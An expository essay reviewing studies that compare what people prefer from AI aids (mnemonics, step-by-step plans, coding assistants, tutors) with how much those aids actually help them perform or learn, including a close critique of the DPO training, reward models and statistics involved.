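In an invented example, two students learn a word with mnemonic A in 1 and 2 turns, and two others learn it with B in 3 and 4 turns. The averages are 1.5 and 3.5 turns, so the best estimates of the success rate per turn are 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 for A and 1/3.5 ≈ 0.29 for B. Other students then all vote for B. To keep the arithmetic short, θ is both the success rate and the voting weight here, and the example ignores ties and ratings. The most probable values of θ are then as follows.

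| Votes for B | θ for A | θ for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 | A |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.34 | A |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.38 | A |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.41 | B |

One contrary vote pulls the two estimates towards each other, and three reverse the order, although nothing has changed in how fast anyone learned.

In the full model, the slopes determine how many votes it takes to outweigh a turn count. If the slope were steep for votes and nearly flat for turn counts, the turn counts would have almost no influence. The study doesn't report the slopes, but there are signs that votes dominated. The data contained nearly three times as many votes as turn counts, and at least 181 of the 472 pairs had too few ratings and too few turn counts to be included for anything except their votes. When the researchers fitted the model to 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, only its fit to the turn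 counts was significantly worse on the new data.

### From winners to a trained model

For each word, Balepur and colleagues labeled the mnemonic with the higher θ "chosen" and the other "rejected." They then trained SMART on these pairs with DPO, which doesn't require a separate reward model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the solution described earlier, in which the ideal model multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(R/b) and rescales. Read backwards, that solution gives an output's reward as b times the logarithm of how much likelier the output has become, plus a term that is the same for every output to the same prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. The loss for one pair is

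L = −ln σ( β ln[π(c) / π₀(c)] − β ln[π(r) / π₀(r)] )

Here c is the chosen mnemonic and r the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training would write a given mnemonic for the word, and π₀ is the same probability under the starting model. β is the usual symbol for the earlier b. Training lowers the average of L over all pairs.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen mnemonic and halves that of the rejected one. The difference between the logarithms is then about 1.39. With the β of 0.1 that Balepur and colleagues used, the expression in the outer brackets is about 0.14 and the loss falls only to 0.63. For σ to reach 0.73, the probability of the chosen mnemonic relative to the rejected one would have to grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Because a text's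 probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, mnemonics of 40 pieces would need a relative gain of only 28 percent per piece. With a larger β, a smaller change would be enough.

Each training step is larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

The loss uses only which mnemonic won, not the gap between the two estimates or the Bayesian model's uncertainty about them. A pair with estimates of 0.67 and 0.29 counts as much as one with 0.41 and 0.37, even though the second pair's winner might easily have lost with one vote fewer.

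### What to do with ties

The full model trained on 348 pairs with a clear vote, 117 pairs with a tied vote and 12 pairs with no usable vote. These add up to 477, five more than the 472 pairs the researchers reported collecting, so one of the counts must be slightly off. Without the Bayesian model, they would have had to drop the pairs with tied or unusable votes, about a quarter of their data.

Dropping ties is common practice, and there is evidence for it. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained translation and summarising models with and without pairs of nearly equal quality. Ordinary DPO did worse when they included those pairs, even in a test with only about 800 clear ones. But in their translation data, the winner of each near-tie was decided by a tiny difference in the same automatic score that had ranked the clear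 pairs. In SMART's case, ratings and turn counts could add information that the votes lacked.

How often they did is unclear. When a tied pair had only votes, the Bayesian model could choose a winner only from the minority's votes. For example, if two students called the mnemonics equal and one chose A, A won.

SMART's formula for ties is also odd. In Davidson's version, which Chen and colleagues use, the weight of a tie is 2ν√(λAλB), where λA and λB are the strengths of the two options and ν sets how common ties are. Evenly matched options therefore tie most often. SMART instead gives ties a constant weight, τ, so the chance of a tie depends only on the sum of the two options' weights. Mnemonics with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would tie as often as mnemonics with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. When students call two mnemonics equal, the model therefore counts this as evidence that both are weak, not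 that they are equally good.

Chen and colleagues' own solution is to keep ties labeled as ties instead of picking a winner. They put Davidson's formula (or a similar one by Rao and Kupper) into the DPO loss, so that training on a tied pair moves the two rewards closer together. With this change, adding ties no longer hurt performance.

### What GPT-4 preferred

To test the trained models, Balepur and colleagues had them write mnemonics for 500 new words and asked GPT-4 which of two mnemonics was better. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders, and a mnemonic won only if GPT-4 picked it both times. Anything else counted as a tie, which helps explain why ties are so common in the results.

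| Comparison | First model better | Tie | Second model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example mnemonics, against merely shown ten | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Full model, against the same model before DPO | 29% | 53% | 18% |
| Full model, against a model trained on votes only | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| Combined label, against votes, on the same pairs | 19% | 60% | 21% |

Most of the improvement came from the initial training on mnemonics from the website, and DPO added a smaller gain. Across 500 words, the full model also beat the votes-only model by more than chance would explain. However, the researchers trained each model only once, and a second run might have given somewhat different results.

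The two models in the last row trained on the same pairs and differed only in whether the Bayesian estimate or the vote decided each winner. GPT-4's judgments showed no detectable difference between them. Balepur and colleagues take this as reassurance that adding other signals doesn't worsen a model's results on votes.

The experiment is a weak test because the two labels were so similar. In the main data, the combined label nearly always agreed with the vote. To get enough disagreement to study, the researchers added pairs with just two votes and used only a random sample of the Bayesian model's estimates, which made the estimates noisier. Even then, the two labels gave the same winner in 80 percent of cases. The experiment therefore shows little about what happens when evidence of learning outweighs the vote, since that rarely occurred and some of the disagreement was noise the researchers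 had added.

The full model's advantage over the votes-only model must then come almost entirely from the 129 extra pairs. Ratings and turn counts may have chosen the winners of those pairs well, or 37 percent more training data may help regardless of how the winners are chosen. Training a third model on the same 477 pairs, with random winners where votes were missing or tied, would have distinguished between these explanations.

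The researchers checked the tie-breaks with GPT-4, which chose the Bayesian winner in 40 percent of tied pairs and the loser in 29 percent. Out of 117 pairs, that is about 47 against 34, a difference that could well be due to chance.

### A judge chosen for agreeing with votes

All these results depend on GPT-4's judgments of mnemonics. The researchers accepted it as a judge because it agreed with people on 80 percent of 200 test pairs. They had chosen those pairs from the mnemonic website for having the widest gaps in quality, as estimated from users' votes. On the pairs from the flashcard study, which were harder to tell apart, GPT-4 picked the students' favourite 51 percent of the time and the other mnemonic 26 percent.

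GPT-4 was thus only a rough substitute for people's votes, and it had no information about how quickly anyone learned. Reward models failed with step-by-step plans in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), so there is little reason to think a model would be better than students at guessing from the text how quickly people learn.

No students studied with the trained model's mnemonics, so the study has no evidence that they help students learn. GPT-4's verdicts could have been the same even if the full model's mnemonics helped students learn no faster than the votes-only model's, or slowed them down. Maryland Today nevertheless reports Balepur's view that SMART can write mnemonics that are both engaging and educationally effective. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated SMART mainly on one of their three measures, which they attribute to limited space and data.

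Such a test is feasible. Kang, Gwon and colleagues (2025) built *PhoniTale*, a system that writes keyword mnemonics across languages as different as English and Korean, and tested people's short-term recall with its mnemonics, human-written ones and those of earlier systems. A similar recall test of SMART's mnemonics before and after DPO would have shown whether the students' feedback helped later students.

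### The experts' comparison

Two researchers who study memory and mnemonics assessed SMART's final mnemonics for 50 words, along with mnemonics for the same words from GPT-4 (which had seen ten good examples) and from a professional writer paid $3 for each one. They answered yes or no to the questions about keywords and scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

| | SMART | GPT-4 | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
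| Keyword sounds like the word | 86% | 94% | 96% |
| Keyword is simpler than the word | 67% | 58% | 91% |
| Clarity of explanation | 3.10 | 3.17 | 3.64 |
| Strength of link | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.99 |
| Ease of picturing it | 1.91 | 2.52 | 3.38 |

Balepur and colleagues conclude that SMART matched GPT-4 at a much lower running cost. That is roughly right for clarity and strength, which they consider most important, but GPT-4's mnemonics were clearly easier to picture. They also credit the students' feedback, which doesn't follow because the experts never saw mnemonics from the pre-DPO version of SMART. The initial training on website mnemonics may explain most of SMART's performance.

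The writer scored higher on every measure, though it's uncertain how much the scores relate to memory. The researchers doubt that an aid only needs to be easy to picture. Their example is the Franklin aid for "benevolent", which is vivid but only loosely connected to the word's meaning.

### Two goals and one number

Adding more students and a recall test would still leave a problem in the design. A single θ can average out errors when votes, ratings and turns all imperfectly measure the same thing, but the researchers had just argued that being liked and helping people learn are different. If a mnemonic does well on one and badly on the other, no single value of θ describes both.

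Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count when preference data mix several goals without recording which goal each comparison was about. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same rule applying when annotators disagree.

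Suppose the Franklin aid wins every comparison about which aid people like, and the benefit aid wins every comparison about which one teaches faster. If 70 percent of the data concern liking, the Franklin aid wins 70 percent of all comparisons and gets the higher reward, by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If 70 percent concern learning, the benefit aid leads by the same margin. The ranking therefore depends on which kind of data was easier to collect, and votes were much easier to collect than turn counts. SMART's Bayesian model is more flexible because it fits a separate slope to each kind of data, but it must also produce a single ranking.

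Ties are also hard to interpret. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding two options equally good and being unable to rank them because each is better in a different way. The flashcard app had no button for a student who found one mnemonic funnier and the other clearer. That student might well have pressed "equal", and the Bayesian model would still have produced a winner.

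Drago and colleagues give each option one number per goal and expect a clear preference only when one option is better on every goal. Developers must therefore know in advance how many goals there are. Training is also harder, because with two or more goals the loss can't be convex, so optimisation may settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single scale but estimate a range of possible scores for each output. A wide range can mean the output is good by one standard and bad by another. They tried this on Anthropic's votes, some of which concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. Penalising outputs with a wide range made the scoring model much less likely to favour answers in which a user had tricked a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

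The "obtuse" mnemonic would probably have a wide range too, because one student learned quickly from it but it also received a rating of 1. The objection to it is that no student should have to see it, however many would learn quickly from it. So a simpler remedy might be enough, in which a developer rejects offensive mnemonics outright and then ranks the rest by how well people learn from them. Balepur and colleagues had already done the first step by hand, removing 111 of the website's best 1,000 mnemonics because they seemed harmful or too tied to one culture.

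## 2025: the same comparison for step-by-step plans and for coding help

In 2025, Balepur and several colleagues from the flashcard study made the same comparison for step-by-step plans, with far more evidence on what worked. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* describes Planorama, a website where people answered questions using plans written by language models. Each question had a three-minute time limit, so it was soon clear whether a plan had helped.

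### Choosing one plan and following another

The 126 users came from university courses and online forums. They worked on 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions that each required several facts. For one trivia question, users had to find the number of stars on the flag of the country whose citizen married the performer of "Wrecking Ball". The researchers used only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan, and corrected the faulty ones. Four language models wrote the plans, two for each question, with instructions not to give away any answers.

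A typical user read the question and both plans, then picked the plan she thought would help her answer more accurately and quickly, or called them equal. The website then gave her one of the two plans at random, whatever she had picked. The website showed her the plan one step at a time, next to a calculator for maths or a search tool for trivia, and recorded how long she took and whether her first answer was right. The 12 fastest and most accurate users each received an extra $50, which gave users a reason to care which plan worked.

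Users were assigned plans at random, so about half followed the plan they had rejected, and the researchers could check whether people do better with the plan they want. Random assignment also gives the two plans similar users on average. If users had followed the plans they picked, short plans might have looked effective because confident mathematicians preferred them. There would also have been no data on how people do with the plan they turned down, which was the gap in Attygalle's study of images.

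The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to answer a question using a plan. A third of the users made no comparisons, and their results were not clearly different from the other users' results, so making comparisons probably did not affect how well people did.

### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because after the first attempt they would know the answer. Each plan had only about seven users, so one of the two could easily get the stronger ones by luck. The researchers corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test questions together. In its usual form, the chance that a user answers correctly is

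P(correct) = σ(g × (s − d))

Here σ is the logistic function from earlier, s is the user's skill and d is the difficulty of the question with that plan. The number g sets how strongly the chance depends on the gap between skill and difficulty.

In an invented example, g is 1, plan A has a difficulty of 0.5 and plan B a difficulty of 0. The formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
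|---|---|---|
| Strong user (s = 1) | 62% | 73% |
| Weak user (s = −1) | 18% | 27% |

Plan B is better for everyone. But if six strong and two weak users happen to get plan A, and two strong and six weak users get plan B, the expected averages are 51 percent for A and 38 percent for B, so comparing averages would make A look better. Item response theory also uses these users' results on all their other questions, so it can correct for A having stronger users.

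The researchers added a similar formula for time, in which users answer faster the more their skill exceeds the difficulty. They counted only the times of correct answers, because a user who takes a long time to answer incorrectly may be confused or just persistent. The difficulty d depends on both the question and the plan. Both plans are for the same question, so the one with the lower d is more helpful.

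The Planorama model doesn't require g to be positive, and if g were negative, a higher d would go with more correct answers. However, the researchers checked that users were generally faster and more accurate with the plans that the model scored as more helpful. They repeated the comparison using accuracy alone and time alone, and reached the same conclusion about preferences.

### What predicted the more helpful plan

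For each question, the researchers checked whether various predictors picked the plan that had helped users more. A tie counted as half right.

| Predictor | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's opinion of which plan would help a person | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's own success when following the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3 to 60.0% | 50.7 to 53.3% |

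Most users favoured the less helpful plan in 129 of the 300 questions. Together with the percentages, this implies that most favoured the more helpful plan in 152 and were tied in 19. Excluding ties, that is 54 percent agreement, with a 95 percent interval of about 48 to 59 percent. Users may have been guessing, or they may have been slightly able to tell which plan would help.

The third predictor did better than the paper suggests when it describes every predictor as close to random. GPT-4o worked through each plan as an agent, meaning that it could use a calculator or search tool by itself, and its success correctly predicted the more helpful plan in 60 percent of questions. With 300 questions, that is clearly better than chance, though a developer who screened plans this way would still choose the less helpful one four times out of ten. GPT-4o's opinion also beat chance, at 57.5 percent,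 but its lead over the users is small enough to be luck.

The reward models are the most relevant predictors for training, because developers use such models to score outputs. On trivia, they agreed with users' votes 63 percent of the time on average, but picked the more helpful plan only 52 percent of the time. In maths, the averages were 58 and 56 percent, so the models predicted helpfulness about as well as votes. The six models often agreed with one another more than 80 percent of the time, so their results are not independent.

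Reward models do much better on the benchmarks that developers use to compare them than at picking the more helpful plan. RewardBench measures how often a model prefers the answer labelled as better, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists scores of 82 to 90 percent for the three versions of InternLM2 it includes. In Planorama, the InternLM2 reward model picked the more helpful plan for 57 percent of maths questions and 53 percent of trivia questions.

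People might still know what helps them personally, even if the majority doesn't know what helps most people. Random assignment made it possible to check this. Users were rarely faster or more accurate with the plan they had picked than with the one they had rejected, so a model that learned which plans each user preferred would probably not have helped them answer better.

### How well could anyone have done?

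The label "more helpful" is based on about seven attempts with each plan, so noise lowers its agreement with users' votes, as it did in the flashcard study.

Suppose that 80 percent of users answer correctly with the better plan and 65 percent with the worse one. If seven equally skilled users tried each plan and ties were broken at random, the label would be correct 73 percent of the time. Users who always chose the better plan would then agree with the labels only 73 percent of the time, and users who chose it three times out of four would agree about 62 percent of the time. The interval for the real users' agreement is below 62 percent, so on these assumptions they chose the better plan less than three times out of four.

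If the two success rates were 75 and 70 percent instead, even perfect judges would agree with the labels only about 58 percent of the time. That is within the interval, so the data would be compatible with users always knowing which plan is better. Their choice would also matter little, since the worse plan would lead to only one extra wrong answer in 20 questions.

The real labels also use time, which should make them more reliable than in this example, but differences in skill make them less reliable. They contain some signal, because the agent's results matched them 60 percent of the time, and those results didn't depend on which users got which plan. The best achievable agreement is therefore probably at least 60 percent, but it could be much higher.

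The paper does not report how reliable the labels are. Five runs of the estimation procedure agreed perfectly on which plan in each pair was more helpful, and the paper concludes that the method identifies helpfulness consistently. But all five runs used the same attempts by the same users, so their agreement shows that the calculation is stable, but not whether another group of users would have produced the same results. The researchers also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of each user's attempts and tested it on the rest. It predicted correct answers almost as well on the new attempts as on the earlier ones, but this was not true of its predictions of times. This second test also did not check the model's judgments about which plan was more helpful.

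A better check would be to split the users in half, estimate separately for each half which plan is more helpful, and count how often the two estimates agree. The researchers have published their data, so others could do this.

The paper also reports that the better plan in each pair had clearly higher accuracy or shorter times than the worse one. As in the flashcard study, the researchers had sorted the plans by those same results, which guarantees a gap.

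The votes were a weak guide to the measured results, but nobody knows how much of that weakness comes from the measurement, so it is too strong to say that the assumption behind preference training "completely fails" for these plans. Taken at face value, 54 percent agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 if approval and measured help both follow bell curves. Picking the most approved of 16 plans would then improve help by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

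### Short plans and a basketball question

To find out what users based their votes on, the researchers used five simple features of the plans, such as the number of steps and how many words a plan shared with the question. Together these explained about 12 percent of the variation in votes for maths plans and 14 percent for trivia plans, compared with zero and 5 percent of the variation in measured help. Some of this difference may again come from noise, because no feature can predict the random part of a label.

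Users preferred plans with fewer, shorter steps. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites several studies in which models built to mimic human judgments favour longer answers. Planorama's users may have differed because they were about to carry out the steps themselves. Their preference was partly justified on trivia, where shorter plans did help people, but length made no detectable difference in maths.

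The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most users favoured the less helpful plan. In one, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-pointers in each, and the question is how many three-pointers she averages per game. The first plan works with totals. Free throws account for 60 points and two-pointers for 150, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, an average of three per game. The second plan divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 and 10 to leave 9 points, or three three-pointers.

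Most users picked the first plan, but only 30 percent of those who followed it answered correctly on the first attempt, compared with everyone who followed the second. After seeing this result, the researchers guessed that people had chosen the more familiar approach. The second plan's success is easier to explain, since it uses smaller numbers and needs fewer calculations. Users could have noticed this by solving the problem both ways, but they would then no longer have needed a plan.

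In other cases, users could not have identified the better plan by reading more carefully. One question asked which country invented the sport that the Auckland Aces play. Users preferred a plan that used a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool led to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it succeeded.

A correct plan can also fail. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts with unhelpful plans, by people and by the agent. In most of them, the person or agent carried out a sound step incorrectly. One user had to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica" but counted six letters instead of seven. Rewarding a model only for correct plans would not prevent such failures.

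### What programmers accept and how fast they work

Programming allows a similar comparison, because developers of coding assistants can easily count how often people accept a suggestion, and can check whether a program passes its tests. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some had no AI help. Each of the others used a single model, which either suggested code as they typed (autocomplete) or answered questions in a chat window.

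Programmers without AI needed 400 seconds per task on average. The table compares three models that the researchers tested in both forms. The acceptance figures are for autocomplete only.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.19 |

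CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved people nearly as much time as GPT-3.5 did, but they accepted its suggestions least often and gave it the lowest rating. A developer who chose between the two CodeLlama models by either measure would have picked the other one, which saved no time. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance.

Three models are a small sample for a claim about correlation, and GPT-3.5 came first on every measure. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, and so could the time saved with CodeLlama-34b compared with no AI. In the chat version, though, people were about 23 percent faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller model. No model detectably changed how many tasks people finished. Each person tried only one model, so the ratings have the same limitation as those of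 the postal workers, who each knew only one training schedule.

Programmers had understandable reasons to dislike CodeLlama-34b. Over half of those who commented on its autocomplete version complained that it lacked context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. The chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models. The delay annoyed people but didn't measurably slow their work.

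Mozannar and colleagues also found that whether programmers kept a suggestion was a better signal than whether they accepted it. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it. When the researchers checked up to a minute later, accepted code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b was still there more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the results on speed.

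People also rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, though they performed about equally well with both. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of coding tools at Microsoft, notes that developers who accept more suggestions generally report feeling more productive, but that these reports don't necessarily match what they ship. Acceptance may therefore be a good measure of how productive people feel but not of how productive they are.

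### Feeling faster

The best-known measurement of that difference comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

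Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20 percent, but it had increased it by 19 percent. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though, unlike Mozannar's participants, they had worked both with and without AI many times.

Not every trial finds that people overrate AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an experiment in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, some with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), those with Copilot were 56 percent faster but estimated a gain of only about 35 percent. Given the margin of error, the true gain could have been between 21 and 89 percent, so their estimate may have been right.

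METR (2025) considered the programmers' poor estimates a more robust finding than the slowdown, and it is now doubtful that the slowdown applies to newer tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers. In an update on that trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task times by 18 percent for ten people from the first trial and by 4 percent for the new recruits. Both margins of error include zero, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger than these estimates.

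Programmers' preferences interfered with the measurement. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that participants expected AI to help most. If those expectations were right, its estimates of AI's benefit are too low, but there is no data from the people who stayed away to check this.

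Lower pay than in the first trial may also have discouraged people from taking part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, finds that the speedup ranged from about 5 to 25 percent, depending on the tasks and programmers considered.

Self-reported gains have grown much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ when, for example, someone uses AI to build in an hour a chart that would have taken a week but that nobody much needed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected.

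In a newer design, no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants all had eight hours to make the same program run faster. They were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Like Planorama, the pilot compares two aids on the same task without letting participants' preferences determine which one they use.

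### From finished tasks to later recall

These studies all measured how well people performed while they had the aid, not what they remembered later. Forgetting therefore cannot explain why people's opinions differed from their results, and the same was true for the paintings and the physics classes.

Reward models might do better with mnemonics than they did with plans, because mnemonics are shorter and don't involve search tools that can fail. Until someone tests this by measuring recall, developers of memory aids have reason to be cautious.

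If the goal is learning, training on measured results would be no safer than training on user preferences. A plan that splits a problem into tiny steps may produce the most correct answers because it leaves the user little to work out. The next day, that user might not be able to solve a similar problem alone, while someone who had struggled with a vaguer plan could. In Planorama, the first plan would still have counted as more helpful. Mozannar and colleagues likewise say that further studies are needed to find out whether AI help erodes programmers' skills.

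Planorama's users became faster and more accurate as they answered more questions. That could be learning, but they always had a plan in front of them. More skilled users also tended to answer more questions, so part of the improvement may come from weaker users stopping earlier.

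## 2025 to 2026: what students say about AI tutors and what they learn from them

Unlike the Planorama researchers, those who study AI tutors usually take the help away before the test to find out whether people learned something they can use on their own.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students a chatbot for practising mathematics, testing one version that gave unguarded help and another that gave hints. According to *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the main result was that unguarded help raised scores during practice but lowered them later, when students worked alone. The version with hints removed this harm, according to *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), but students learned no more with it than others did with a textbook and notes.

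A student who judged the unguarded chatbot by the practice session would have been judging performance. It is harder to say whether students' opinions of AI tutors generally follow performance, because researchers have asked students different questions. Some asked them to rank tutors or rate their helpfulness, which measures stated preferences. Others asked about confidence in the subject or satisfaction with a course, which can have causes other than the tutor. For example, a student may leave a session confident because she solved everything without the tutor.

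### Better ratings, but no clear gain in learning

In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 197 college students online for a one-hour lesson on combining words and pictures in teaching materials. The students did 13 exercises and got feedback on each answer. For 87 students, the feedback was fixed text that educators had written for an existing course, with a link to the full set of lecture slides. The other 110 got feedback from GPT-5, with the most relevant slide and optional narration.

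Students were more satisfied with the AI feedback than with the educators' feedback, rating them 4.46 and 4.19 out of 5 on average. They also found the AI feedback clearer, more specific and more motivating, and said it took less mental effort. Both groups improved on a test taken before and after the exercises, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

The paper's title calls the learning "equivalent", but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The reported statistics imply a difference in test scores of about 0.14 standard deviations, and the margin of error allows for one of about 0.4. The difference in satisfaction was about 0.28 standard deviations, so the AI feedback could have improved learning as much as it improved satisfaction. Ratings differed most, by about 0.6 standard deviations, on how specific the feedback was. Students were probably right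 about that, since the educators' text stayed the same each time a student resubmitted an answer.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, cite a meta-analysis with a similar pattern. Across studies of programming courses, students with AI tools worked faster, scored higher on their tasks and nearly always viewed the tools favourably, but did not learn significantly more than students without them.

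Bergh and Vassar's own experiment includes a delayed test, which is rare in this research. They gave 55 computer science students, most of them beginners, half an hour for three programming tasks. One group could use ChatGPT and the other Google with its AI features turned off. Afterwards, the students answered ten questions from memory about the tasks and their own solutions, then answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

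| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students called their own | 45% | 81% |

Bergh and Vassar report no measure of preference, satisfaction or perceived learning, so their study can't show whether this is another case of people favouring a tool that leaves them remembering less. Students rated their mental effort, the difficulty of the tasks and their sense of owning the code. Both groups found the later tasks harder, but reported effort rose less in the ChatGPT group. On average, students in that group claimed less than half the code as their own, which suggests they knew how much of the work ChatGPT had done. They may also have known that they had learned less.

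The recall scores are also an imperfect measure of learning. One question asked students to write down a line of code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85 percent of the search group and 48 percent of the ChatGPT group could do this accurately. Someone who pasted in a finished program has little reason to remember its lines, but may know as much about programming as before. Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while the other 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check it. The ChatGPT group also spent less time with the material, finishing in about 16 minutes compared with 24 for the search group.

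The difference in recall appeared by the end of the session and did not clearly grow over the next two days, but the first test gave everyone practice retrieving the answers, which may have slowed forgetting. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study in which AI help improved beginners' Python programs but did not significantly affect what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

### Confidence and preference pointing in different directions

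*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (Yong, Estey and Nacenta, 2026) covers both the self-reported confidence and the preferences of twelve students from an algorithms course at the University of Victoria. The students attended up to three sessions of about 90 minutes. In each session they watched a lecture on a new topic, tried to program the algorithm with one kind of support, and then took a quiz without it. The support was a human tutor, a website that animates algorithms step by step, or Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which ran a GPT-4-class model at the time.

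Students filled in a questionnaire about their confidence with algorithms before the lecture and again after the quiz. After the last session, they ranked the three kinds of support by usefulness.

| Support | Average rise in confidence (133-point scale) | Overall preference | Average quiz score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 6.5 | First | 5.6 |
| Animated algorithm | 10.5 | Last | 5.4 |
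| AI chatbot | 8.8 | Second | 4.4 |

Yong and colleagues find it alarming that the chatbot raised confidence more than the tutor did but led to the lowest scores. They estimate a 97 percent probability that the tutor led to higher scores than the chatbot, which is fairly strong evidence for such a small study. The evidence that the chatbot raised confidence more is weaker, with a probability of 82 percent.

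It is also doubtful that talking to the chatbot made students more confident. Three of the 12 students never asked it anything, and the more often students used it, the less their confidence rose. One student who had asked it to write a whole function said, "I'm doing no learning". Yong and colleagues suggest that students gained confidence when they felt they had done the work themselves. That would also explain why the animations raised confidence most, even though students often got little practical help from them.

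Students' preferences were a better guide than their confidence in one respect, because they ranked the human tutor first and the tutor's sessions had the highest average score. But they preferred the chatbot to the animations, even though the animations led to higher scores. The exception was following an algorithm's steps, for which they ranked the animations highest.

These results might not hold for other tutors or newer chatbots. The human tutor was the study's first author, who had also recorded the lectures, and the chatbot was much less capable than the models of late 2026.

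### Higher exam scores, but no more satisfaction

A much larger trial showed nearly the opposite pattern to Zhao's study. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) worked with 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics, optimisation and data analysis. They helped instructors build their own AI aids instead of supplying one chatbot. Some instructors made tutors that set practice questions, and others made simulated clients for students to interview.

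The researchers randomly chose which classes would use their AI aids straight away and which would wait a term. They compared how much each group's results had changed from earlier years. The exam scores came only from exams that students took without AI.

| Outcome | Estimated effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scores | +0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |
| Satisfaction | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.10 |
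| Engagement, such as attendance | −0.07 | −0.35 to 0.20 |

These estimates count each student separately. When the researchers analysed class averages instead, the effect on exam scores was 0.26. The intervals are wide because the researchers randomised by class, and the exam results come from only 44 class-terms during the trial. The true effect on satisfaction could be zero, a small rise or a larger fall.

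A university that judged the AI aids by student satisfaction, measured by the usual end-of-term scores for courses and instructors, would have found no benefit. But a student who found the AI useful might still give the course the same score as before, because the lectures and the workload were the same.

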